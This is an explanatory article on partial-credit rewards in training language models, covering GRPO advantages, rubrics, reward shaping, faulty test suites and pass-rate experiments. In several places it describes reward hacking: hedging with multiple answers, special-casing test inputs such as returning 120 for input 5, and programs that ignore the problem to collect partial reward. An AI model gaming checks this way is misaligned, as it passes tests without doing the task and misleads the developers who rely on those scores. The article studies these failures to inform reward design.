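# Partial credit in the training of language models: hedged answers and easy subgoals

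## Rewards, rollouts and partial credit

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Large language models produce text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Developers use reinforcement learning late in training, after the model has learned to write from a large body of text. The model attempts a problem, a checker gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training software changes the model's parameters slightly in response.

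Much of this training uses tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programming exercises with tests. The simplest reward for such a task, which many papers call a binary reward, is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. Partial credit is a reward between 0 and 1 for meeting some of the task's requirements. It provides a training signal when full success is rare, but it also lets a model collect reward without solving the task, for instance by listing several possible answers or handling only the easy cases.

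### How a reward changes a model

A training step starts from a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The model writes several responses, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. Each complete response is called a rollout, and the responses to one prompt form a rollout group. Group sizes vary. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 64 rollouts per question, while *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 16.

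A verifier then assigns a reward to each rollout. The verifier may be a test suite that runs a program, a matcher that compares an answer with a reference, or a judge model, which is another language model that grades the response.

A raw reward is hard to interpret alone. A score of 0.5 is good on a problem where most attempts earn 0 and poor on one where most earn 1. Training therefore uses the advantage, which measures how far a rollout's reward lies above or below what the model usually earns on that prompt. An older method, proximal policy optimization, estimates the usual reward with a second neural network, typically about as large as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* dropped that network and used the rollout group itself as the yardstick. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), computes the advantage of rollout *i* as

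$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the rollout's reward, $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation.

If one rollout in a group of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The correct rollout's reward is 0.75 above the mean, and the other three are 0.25 below it. The average squared distance from the mean is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives the correct rollout an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

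The training software multiplies each advantage by the change in parameters that would make that response more probable. As Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *ExTra*, a positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and one near zero has little effect. Every token of a rollout carries the same advantage, so when a solution is wrong, training makes a sound first step less likely along with the error that follows it. GRPO also clips the update, which removes the gain from changing a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round. According to *DAPO*, most algorithms set that proportion at 20 per cent.

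The advantages in a group always add up to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, so the model learns only from the contrast between rollouts. The scale of the reward drops out as well. *DAPO* pays +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and a group with one success in four still gets 1.73 and −0.58. For partial credit this has an awkward consequence, which a few groups of four make plain:

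| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0.22 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0.41 | 1.51, 0.30, −0.90, −0.90 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.22 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When no other response in its group scores higher, training reinforces a half-right response exactly as strongly as it would a fully correct one in its place. Training discourages the same response just as strongly if it is grouped with three correct ones.

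Dividing by the standard deviation causes this, and some methods skip that step. One of them, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other rollouts in the group. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested it alongside GRPO. If the other three rollouts in a group of four earn 0, RLOO gives a correct rollout an advantage of 1 and a half-right one 0.5, which preserves the difference in reward.

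### When every rollout earns the same reward

In the last row of the table, the standard deviation is zero, so the GRPO formula is undefined. By convention, the software sets every advantage in such a group to zero. The model therefore learns nothing from a group with identical rewards, whether all the rollouts were right or all were wrong.

The model has little left to learn from a problem it always solves. A problem it never solves may be the most useful one in the set, but all-or-nothing reward gives no signal on it. This is the sparse-reward problem, in which full success is so rare that many groups contain only zero rewards.

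If each rollout succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *N* rollouts contains no success with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. At a success rate of 10 per cent, 66 per cent of groups of four and 19 per cent of groups of sixteen are all wrong. At 1 per cent, 85 per cent of groups of sixteen are all wrong. Real runs reach similar levels. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that every rollout had zero advantage in 74 per cent of groups on a set of Python exercises.

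As one remedy, *DAPO* discards groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones, which takes more computation. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the expected number of rollouts needed to see at least one success and one failure as 1 / (*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1, or about 10 at a success rate of 10 per cent and, by the same formula, about 100 at 1 per cent. Hu and colleagues object that filtering also discards the hard problems, which they think are the ones a model can learn the most from.

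Rare successes cause a milder problem in the groups that remain. When one response in a group of four succeeds, three of the four advantages are negative, so most of the update makes responses less likely. *HPO* (2026) treats this imbalance as a separate problem and gives the negative advantages less weight.

Partial credit changes the reward instead, so that wrong responses can receive different scores. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) reports an example from question answering. With a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the task reward stayed at 0.0 for several hundred steps. After a switch to a reward for overlapping words, it reached 0.23 by the fifth step, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The model could now learn from differences in reward within groups, though higher-scoring responses are not necessarily closer to a correct one.

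### Three kinds of partial credit

The usual form of partial credit for code is the share of unit tests that a program passes. A unit test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected output. Li and colleagues define the pass-rate reward as this share, and the all-or-nothing reward as 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Suppose an exercise asks for the second-largest number in a list and has ten tests, two of which use lists with repeated numbers. A program that fails only on lists with repeated numbers passes eight tests, so its pass-rate reward is 0.8 and its all-or-nothing reward is 0.

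When an answer has several components, the reward can be the fraction that match the reference. *Jigsaw-R1* (2025) trains models to reassemble an image from shuffled tiles. The model lists a position for every tile, and the accuracy reward is the fraction of positions that are correct, so getting six out of nine right gives a reward of 0.67.

Short text answers can receive partial credit for matching some of the reference's words. The common measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the response's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the response). If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "Curie", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, while an exact-match reward is 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares these two rewards with a variant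 that also gives partial credit for formatting. An answer with no matching words receives 0.1 if the response follows the required format.

For the many tasks that have no reference answer a program could match, developers use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge model checks one by one. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt in medicine and science. They gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7, "optional" ones 0.3 and "pitfalls" (mistakes to avoid) 0.9.

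Imagine a question about sudden chest pain with one criterion of each sort:

- The response tells the person to seek emergency care (essential, 1.0).
- It lists symptoms that make the case more urgent (important, 0.7).
- It explains possible causes (optional, 0.3).
- It avoids recommending medicines without knowing the person's history (pitfall, 0.9).

The weights total 2.9. A response that does everything except send the person to emergency care earns 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66. The score is a weighted sum, so one item can make up for another.

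Rewarding a response for avoiding mistakes can give credit to one with no useful content. In the scheme above, such a response still avoids recommending medicines, so it earns 0.9 / 2.9 = 0.31. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same property, since it adds the weight of every undesirable feature that is absent. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets out a version that gives mistakes a negative weight, divides by the positive weights only and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a response with no useful content earns nothing.

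All-or-nothing reward fits into the same framework. Gunjal and colleagues note that it is a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1.

### Reward without the result

The reward used in training is a proxy for something that nobody can measure directly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) distinguishes this proxy reward from the ground-truth reward, which would capture exactly what the developers intend. For example, unit tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive, and a check on the final answer to a mathematics problem usually ignores the steps that led to it.

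Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The two forms that matter most for partial credit are hedging and special-casing. Hedging is giving several candidate answers, or a vague one, so that some part earns credit. *A²Search* (2025) reported that the number of answers per question rose rapidly when its reward did little to discourage extra answers. Special-casing is writing a program that returns the expected output for particular test inputs without solving the problem. For example, a program meant to compute factorials might contain a line that returns 120 when the input is 5, because one of the tests uses 5.

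All-or-nothing reward can also be hacked, since a program that special-cases every test earns 1. Partial credit makes the first step toward this hack easier. A program that special-cases one test out of ten earns 0.1, which is enough for a large positive advantage in a group where the other rollouts earn 0.

A reward can strengthen the trick only after the model produces it. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting with a single prompt, that a wrong reward on responses the model hardly ever gives has a negligible effect on training. So the danger of a flawed scoring rule depends partly on what the model was already likely to write.

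### Scoring a benchmark and training on a score

Benchmarks, the standard problem sets that researchers use to compare models, involve the same choice. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) measures both puzzle accuracy, which counts only logic puzzles with every assignment correct, and cell accuracy, which counts individual correct assignments. A model that fills in 18 of a puzzle's 20 cells correctly scores 0 on puzzle accuracy and 0.9 on cell accuracy.

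The choice between strict and graded scoring can change how models compare. On *PhysMent* (2026), a physics benchmark, GPT-5.5 has a strict accuracy of 50.0 per cent and a graded score, with credit for each sub-answer, of 0.583. GLM-5 is close on strict accuracy, at 45.2 per cent, but its graded score is only 0.351. The two measures must use different checks, because otherwise every full success would count as 1 in both and the graded score could not be lower. *PhysMent* attributes the gap to GLM-5 more often reaching the right final value while missing intermediate ones.

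A lenient grading rule makes a benchmark score misleading, but in training it changes the model. If a faulty matcher adds 0.2 to the reward of every response, the benchmark average rises by 0.2 and every advantage in a training group stays the same. If the matcher instead gives 0.2 only to wrong responses that list three answers, and a tenth of a model's responses do this, the benchmark average rises by 0.02, which few people would notice. But in a training group of four where the other three rollouts earn 0, the response with three answers has an advantage of 1.73, the same as a correct answer would have had. The update then makes such responses more common in later groups.

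## Why adding up points favours the easy parts

Over many updates, training moves a model towards behaviour that earns more reward on average. This average, called the expected reward, is the sum of each possible reward multiplied by its probability. Switching from pass-rate to all-or-nothing reward can reverse the ranking of two programs, even if every test is correct.

### Sums and products

Suppose a task has *n* items, which may be unit tests or the criteria of a rubric. Item *i* has weight $w_i$, and the model meets it with probability $p_i$. If the weights add up to 1, the expected reward under a weighted sum is

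$$E[R_{\text{sum}}] = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n$$

The formula holds even when the items depend on one another, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. *Beyond Binary* (2026) defines partial success on programming tasks this way. The pass-rate reward is the special case in which every test has the same weight.

Raising $p_j$ by a small amount raises the expected reward by $w_j$ times that amount, regardless of the model's chances of passing the other items. A model that never passes the hard tests therefore gains as much from the same improvement on an easy test as a model that always passes them.

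If the items are independent, meaning that passing one makes passing another neither more nor less likely, the expected all-or-nothing reward is a product:

$$E[R_{\text{all}}] = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

The gain from raising $p_j$ is now the product of all the other probabilities. If the model never meets one of the other items, improving item *j* gains nothing.

Take ten tests of equal weight. The model passes each of eight easy tests 90 per cent of the time and each of two hard tests 10 per cent of the time. Its expected pass rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and its expected all-or-nothing reward is 0.9<sup>8</sup> × 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.0043. The table compares two improvements of ten percentage points:

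| Improvement | Gain in expected pass rate | Gain in expected all-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|
| One easy test, from 90 to 100 per cent | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| One hard test, from 10 to 20 per cent | 0.01 | 0.0043 |

Under all-or-nothing reward, the improvement on the hard test is worth nine times as much as the one on the easy test, but under the pass rate they are worth the same. The improvement on the easy test also usually takes less learning, because the model passes that test in some of its attempts and training has successes to reinforce. If no rollout in the group passes a hard test, that test adds zero to every reward and has no effect on the advantages.

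The same arithmetic applies to rubrics, except where the designer groups several criteria and awards the group's points only if a response meets all of them.

All-or-nothing reward gives the better incentive here but provides a very weak training signal. The expected reward is 0.0043, so about one attempt in 230 succeeds, and 93 per cent of groups of sixteen attempts contain no successes.

### A full algorithm against brute force

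A real program's tests are rarely independent, since one mistake in reading the input can fail all of them. The next example does not assume independence.

An exercise gives a list of items, each with a weight and a value, and asks for the most valuable selection that fits in a bag. Eight of its ten tests use short lists and two use very long ones, with a time limit. The model has two ways of answering:

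- Program A attempts the full algorithm, which is fast enough for long lists. The model gets it right 30 per cent of the time, and then it passes all ten tests. Otherwise the program crashes and passes none.
- Program B is brute force and tries every possible selection. It always passes the eight tests with short lists and always runs out of time on the other two.

When the reward is the fraction of tests passed, A earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 on average, while B earns 0.8 every time. Under all-or-nothing reward, A still earns 0.3 on average, but B earns 0. A's ten tests pass or fail together, so its chance of passing them all is 30 per cent, not the 0.3<sup>10</sup> (about six in a million) given by multiplying their separate probabilities.

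With a pass-rate reward, a model therefore does better by writing B until it can get the full algorithm right more than 80 per cent of the time. With an all-or-nothing reward, any chance of success makes A the better choice. The pass-rate reward is a problem only if the developers want a program that handles long lists. If every user had a short list, B would be the better program and the pass rate would rank the two correctly.

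The advantages inside a rollout group show where the pressure comes from. Suppose three rollouts in a group of four use brute force and one attempts the full algorithm:

| Outcome of the one attempt at A | Reward used | Rewards in the group | GRPO advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Pass rate | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.73 |
| Succeeds | All or nothing | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 |
| Fails | Pass rate | 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | −1.73 |
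| Fails | All or nothing | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The two rewards have the same effect on successful attempts at A and differ only in their effect on failed ones. All-or-nothing reward does not change the probability of a failed attempt, because brute force fails too. The pass-rate reward makes the failed attempt less likely, including the early tokens in which the model chose the full algorithm. At a success rate of 30 per cent, the average advantage of A is 0.3 × 1.73 = 0.52 under all-or-nothing reward and 0.3 × 1.73 − 0.7 × 1.73 = −0.69 under the pass-rate reward.

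GRPO also moves the break-even point. It divides by the standard deviation, so a small gain over brute force counts as much as a large loss, and in this group A needs a success rate above 50 per cent. RLOO does not divide, so A gains 0.2 from a success and loses 0.8 from a failure, and the break-even point returns to 80 per cent.

### Raising the score to a power or adding a bonus

One fix is to raise the pass rate to a power *k*, which shrinks partial scores but leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. A's expected reward stays at 0.3, and B's becomes 0.8<sup>*k*</sup>. B's expected reward is 0.64 at *k* = 2, 0.33 at *k* = 5 and 0.26 at *k* = 6, so 6 is the smallest whole number at which A has the higher expected reward.

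Another repair mixes the two rewards. If a share *L* of the total depends on full success, the reward is

$$R = (1 - L) \times \text{pass rate} + L \times \text{all-or-nothing reward}$$

Program A earns 0.3 on average at any value of *L*, because both parts of its reward average 0.3. Program B earns 0.8(1 − *L*), which falls below 0.3 only when *L* exceeds 0.625. Program A, the full algorithm, is therefore the better choice only when more than five-eighths of the reward depends on full success.

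Both thresholds depend on how often the model succeeds at A:

| Success rate of A | Smallest whole *k* that favours A | *L* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.375 |
| 30% | 6 | 0.625 |
| 10% | 11 | 0.875 |
| 1% | 21 | 0.9875 |

Developers use partial credit when full success is rare, which is when the repairs need the most extreme settings. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the bonus version is nearly an all-or-nothing reward. The thresholds also depend on the tests. If brute force passed nine tests out of ten instead of eight, *k* would have to be 12 to favour A at a success rate of 30 per cent. A single setting for a whole training set will therefore be too weak for some problems and too strict for others.

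These calculations assume that training follows the expected reward, which is not quite true of GRPO. In the group with three brute-force programs and one failed attempt at A, raising the rewards to the power of 6 changes them from 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0 to 0.26, 0.26, 0.26 and 0. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, so the failed attempt still has an advantage of −1.73. The repair has no effect on such a group unless brute force earns exactly 0. Under RLOO, the same power gives A a small positive average advantage of 0.3 × 0.74 − 0.7 × 0.26 = 0.04.

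### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Long before language models, researchers often gave learning systems small extra rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. They sometimes found that a system learned to collect these rewards instead of doing the task. In a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned a reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a football robot that gets an extra reward for reaching the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball to touch it repeatedly, and never tries to score.

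Klassen reduces the cyclist example to a short line of positions. The rider loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. With a bonus of 3 for each step forward, the rider gains 2 points by going forward and still loses 1 by going back. Each round trip therefore earns 1 point, so a rider who repeats it forever collects more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which added rewards are safe. They used a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward for each move. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

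The designer first picks a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to every state. The extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is then

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, or equals 1 if they count in full. Adding this reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any choice of potential. In the cyclist's case, the potential rises by 3 with each position nearer the goal, so a step forward earns an extra 3 and a step back loses it again. A round trip costs 2, as it did without the bonus.

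In the proof, the intermediate terms cancel. With γ = 1, a path through states 0, 1 and 2 collects an extra reward of (Φ<sub>1</sub> − Φ<sub>0</sub>) + (Φ<sub>2</sub> − Φ<sub>1</sub>) = Φ<sub>2</sub> − Φ<sub>0</sub>. The extra reward therefore depends only on the first and last states, not on the route between them.

In any task that stops, the end state also matters. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that for an episode of *N* steps the total reward with shaping equals the original total plus γ<sup>*N*</sup>Φ(*s<sub>N</sub>*) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>). The agent's actions can't change the starting state, but they affect the final one. In his example, one ending has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, arriving at the first earns 1,000γ and arriving at the second earns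 100 + 10γ, so the ending with no true reward scores higher whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

The remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each move subtracts the potential the previous move added, but no move follows the last one to subtract what it added.

Partial credit at the end of a response fails this condition. All responses to a given prompt start from the same state and end at potential zero, so any safe addition to the reward would have to be the same for all of them. The pass-rate reward instead adds 0.8 to the all-or-nothing reward for brute force and 0 for the full algorithm, whether the full algorithm succeeds or crashes.

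Suppose instead that the potential is the share of tests the current draft passes, and that it resets to zero on submission. A model that writes the brute-force program gains 0.8 when the draft is ready and loses 0.8 when it submits, for a total of 0. If it improves the draft into a correct, fast program before submitting, it gains 0.8 and then 0.2, loses 1 on submission and receives the true reward of 1, for a total of 1. The all-or-nothing reward gives the same totals.

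This form of shaping removes the incentive to stop at brute force, but it would not help in GRPO, which computes a single advantage from the total reward, because it leaves the totals unchanged. It can help only a method that credits individual steps. In Klassen's account of one of the 1999 experiments, an agent has to collect numbered flags on a grid in order, then reach a goal. The potential depends on the number of flags collected so far, which gives credit for subgoals without changing the best route.

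Ng and colleagues also proved a converse to the theorem, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, writes that no other form is guaranteed to be safe for every possible task dynamics. Another form may still be safe in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes of reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

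Partial credit can be harmless in the bag exercise, because a model that always wrote a correct fast program would earn 1, the maximum, under either reward. But the two rewards favour different programs at this model's current success rate of 30 per cent. Partial credit for code is therefore most dangerous while a model is still weak at the hard part. Greater ability does not remove the problem where a scoring rule gives full marks to a response that does not solve the task, as a lenient matcher may do for a list of answers.

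### When the easy part leads to the hard part

In the example so far, a model has to give up brute force to attempt the full algorithm. But the easy part is often a component of the hard one. A model that can write a correct slow program has learned to read the input, apply the rules of the problem and print the answer in the right format, and a fast program must do all of these things too.

Suppose full success takes two skills, correct logic and speed. The model gets the logic right 5 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent of the programs with correct logic are also fast enough. Correct logic alone passes the eight tests with short lists, and wrong logic passes none. The probability of full success is then 0.0025, so 96 per cent of groups of sixteen rollouts have no full success to learn from. When the reward is the pass rate, the rewards in a group are all zero only if no rollout gets the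 logic right, which happens in 44 per cent of groups. The other 56 per cent reinforce correct logic.

If training with partial credit raises the success rate on logic to 90 per cent, the probability of full success is 0.045, even though the model is no better at speed. Only 48 per cent of groups of sixteen then lack a full success, so the model could learn the hard part from an all-or-nothing reward.

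The pass rate does not discourage speed either when an attempt at it leaves the logic intact. A correct slow program earns 0.8 and a correct fast one earns 1, so the attempt cannot lower the score. As the program becomes more likely to be fast, the expected pass rate still rises only a fifth as much as the expected all-or-nothing reward, because 0.8 is already secure. The argument for partial credit therefore depends on whether a failed attempt at the hard part keeps the easy points. The easy points are a step towards the full solution if it does, but they discourage the attempt if it puts them at risk, as in the choice between A and B.

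The behaviour with the highest expected reward is the optimum, but whether training reaches it depends on what the model already writes. If all the rollouts in a group use brute force, every reward is 0.8 under the pass rate and 0 under all-or-nothing reward, so all the advantages are zero in both cases. The model therefore keeps using brute force under either reward, even though the two have different optima.

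The theorem on potentials also does not establish that shaping speeds up learning, as Bahrpeyma notes. He reports experiments with neural networks in which adding a constant to the potential improved the results, although in theory a constant makes no difference. A badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration, as Parr points out, but it does not change the best policy. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately leaves non-zero potentials on final states, accepting a weaker guarantee about the best policy in return for faster learning.

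Training experiments with language models have produced both outcomes. In *Agnostics* (2025), a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran but gave a wrong answer led a model to write programs that ignored the problem. Li and colleagues compared the pass-rate and all-or-nothing rewards directly and found that the pass-rate reward sped up learning early in training but did not improve final performance. That is the expected result if the easy tests mostly helped the model reach solutions it would have found more slowly without partial credit.

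## Paying for the share of unit tests passed

Li and colleagues' result is surprising because the pass-rate reward has two advantages in theory. It gives a training signal on problems that no rollout in the group solves. It also changes little when a few tests are wrong, whereas a correct program can lose the entire all-or-nothing reward because of one wrong test.

### What a few faulty tests cost

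Suppose a program is correct, and each of the problem's 50 tests has a 1 per cent chance of rejecting it by mistake, independently of the other tests. The program then passes all 50 with probability 0.99<sup>50</sup> = 0.605, so an all-or-nothing reward pays it only about 60 per cent of the time. Its expected pass rate is still 99 per cent. The gap widens as the number of tests grows:

| Chance that a test wrongly rejects a correct program | Expected pass rate | Passes all of 10 tests | Passes all of 50 tests | Passes all of 100 tests |
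|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% |

Extra tests make it harder for a wrong program to pass them all, but they also give a correct program more chances to fail one.

The calculation suits intermittent errors, such as a time limit that a program misses only when the machine is busy, but a test with a wrong expected output rejects correct programs every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes the opposite fault, in which a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program on every rollout. If 1 per cent of all tests are permanently faulty, about 60 per cent of problems with 50 tests have no faulty tests. On the other 40 per cent, every rollout earns 0 under the all-or-nothing reward, even when the program is correct, so the problem contributes nothing to training, as if it were too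 hard for the model. Under the pass-rate reward, a correct program that fails one faulty test out of 50 earns 0.98, which is normally the highest reward in its group.

Faulty tests are common even in well-known collections. In the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, a model changes the code of real software projects and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, and reported an audit of it that July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the public tasks. In a separate review, experienced software engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent.

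Some of these faults are low-coverage tests, which instead let incomplete work pass. They were the main fault in 4.1 per cent of tasks according to the agents and 9.4 per cent according to the engineers. That leaves 23 to 25 per cent of tasks in which the main fault can make a correct program fail. The tests may require details that the prompt never mentioned, or the prompt may contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test requires two. The audit closely examined only the tasks its filter had flagged. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24 per cent of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

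These figures are for tasks, and the share of individual tests that are faulty can be much smaller. If each task had 50 tests and 0.7 per cent of all tests were faulty, independently of one another, about 30 per cent of tasks would have at least one faulty test.

Collections that developers use for training have the same weakness. CodeContests is a large set of programming-competition problems, each with solutions listed as correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the listed solutions for 122 of the problems and found that some of them failed the tests on 35 problems. Some problems allow several right outputs but have a test that accepts only one. Other tests use inputs that break the problem's rules, because the collection's builders produced them by automatically altering valid inputs. *CodeContests+* (2025) also reports many incorrect tests in CodeContests.

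Tests can also compare outputs incorrectly. In an example from *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), a program divides one number by another and prints the result to ten decimal places, well within the error the problem allows. It fails the tests in a collection called TACO, which compares the printed text with the reference as a string.

Some developers have no official test outputs, so they run several model-written solutions and treat the most common output as correct. *X-Coder* (2026) measured an error rate of 5.27 per cent for this method with eight solutions. If the errors were independent, a correct program would pass all 20 tests in a suite only 34 per cent of the time. But the errors probably cluster on the problems that the eight solutions get wrong, which would leave more problems with a fully correct suite than independent errors would.

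The pass-rate reward helps with a faulty test only if the rest of the suite still works. The post on SWE-bench Pro mentions tests that require the exact class name from the original code. If every test in a suite calls the class by a name that the prompt never gave, a correct program fails them all and gets 0 under either reward. The pass rate also doesn't help with tests that are too weak, since a wrong program gets credit for each one it passes. Accepting wrong programs may do more damage than rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas wrong acceptances that a model can learn to trigger can stall training or make it collapse.

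Developers can also repair the tests. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, explains that the company ran known solutions on every available test and discarded tests on which the solutions disagreed. Where the solutions agreed with one another but none matched the test, Mistral replaced the expected output with theirs. During training, the verifier picked 20 tests at random for each rollout group, which reduces the effect of any faulty tests that remain. If one of a problem's 50 tests is faulty, a random 20 leave it out 60 per cent of the time, so even an all-or-nothing reward scheme rewards correct programs in most rollout groups.

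### An experiment with deliberately wrong results

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much error a pass-rate reward can tolerate. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on short Python exercises with three tests each. During training, they randomly changed some passes to failures and some failures to passes. They then scored the model on 90 other exercises using the true test results.

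The model's average pass rate on those exercises was 0.487 before training and peaked at 0.900 when it was trained on true results. When each result had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, separately for each program, the peak was 0.854. When the same test gave the wrong result for every program in a group, the peak was 0.893. An error shared by the whole group affects all the programs alike, so it changes their order less than separate errors do.

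In the extreme case, the verifier reverses every result for the whole group. Each reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*, so every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times the true one. When *p* is 10 per cent, the average training update still points in the right direction, at 80 per cent of its normal strength.

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time an exercise came up, so their experiment did not cover permanently faulty tests. They also did not train with an all-or-nothing reward on the same noisy exercises. The argument that the pass rate tolerates test errors better than an all-or-nothing reward therefore still rests on the arithmetic.

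### Three models trained with each reward

Li and colleagues trained three models with each reward and kept all other settings the same. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3-4B (4 billion) reason at length before answering, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not. The training set had 3,521 Python problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from recent competition problems. The 403 test problems were newer ones from the same two sources.

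Each run lasted 768 updates. For every update, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems, so each problem came up about 14 times over the run.

They used GRPO with all three models and repeated the comparison with RLOO on the first. When every other program in a group earns 0, GRPO gives a partly correct program the same advantage as a fully correct one, whereas RLOO preserves the difference in reward. GRPO's scaling also keeps the size of the updates steadier, while RLOO's estimates are unbiased but vary more from group to group.

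The table shows results on the test problems. Pass@1 is the chance that one program from the model passes every test. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

| Model and method | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
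| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Under GRPO, the first model learned faster with the pass-rate reward early in training, but the lead shrank to 0.3 points of pass@1 by the end. Under RLOO the early lead was smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's scaling amplifies partly correct programs when full solutions are scarce.

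The all-or-nothing reward gave a higher pass@16 in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. In three of them, the two rewards gave almost the same pass@1. A model with the same pass@1 as another but a lower pass@16 is concentrating its successes on fewer problems.

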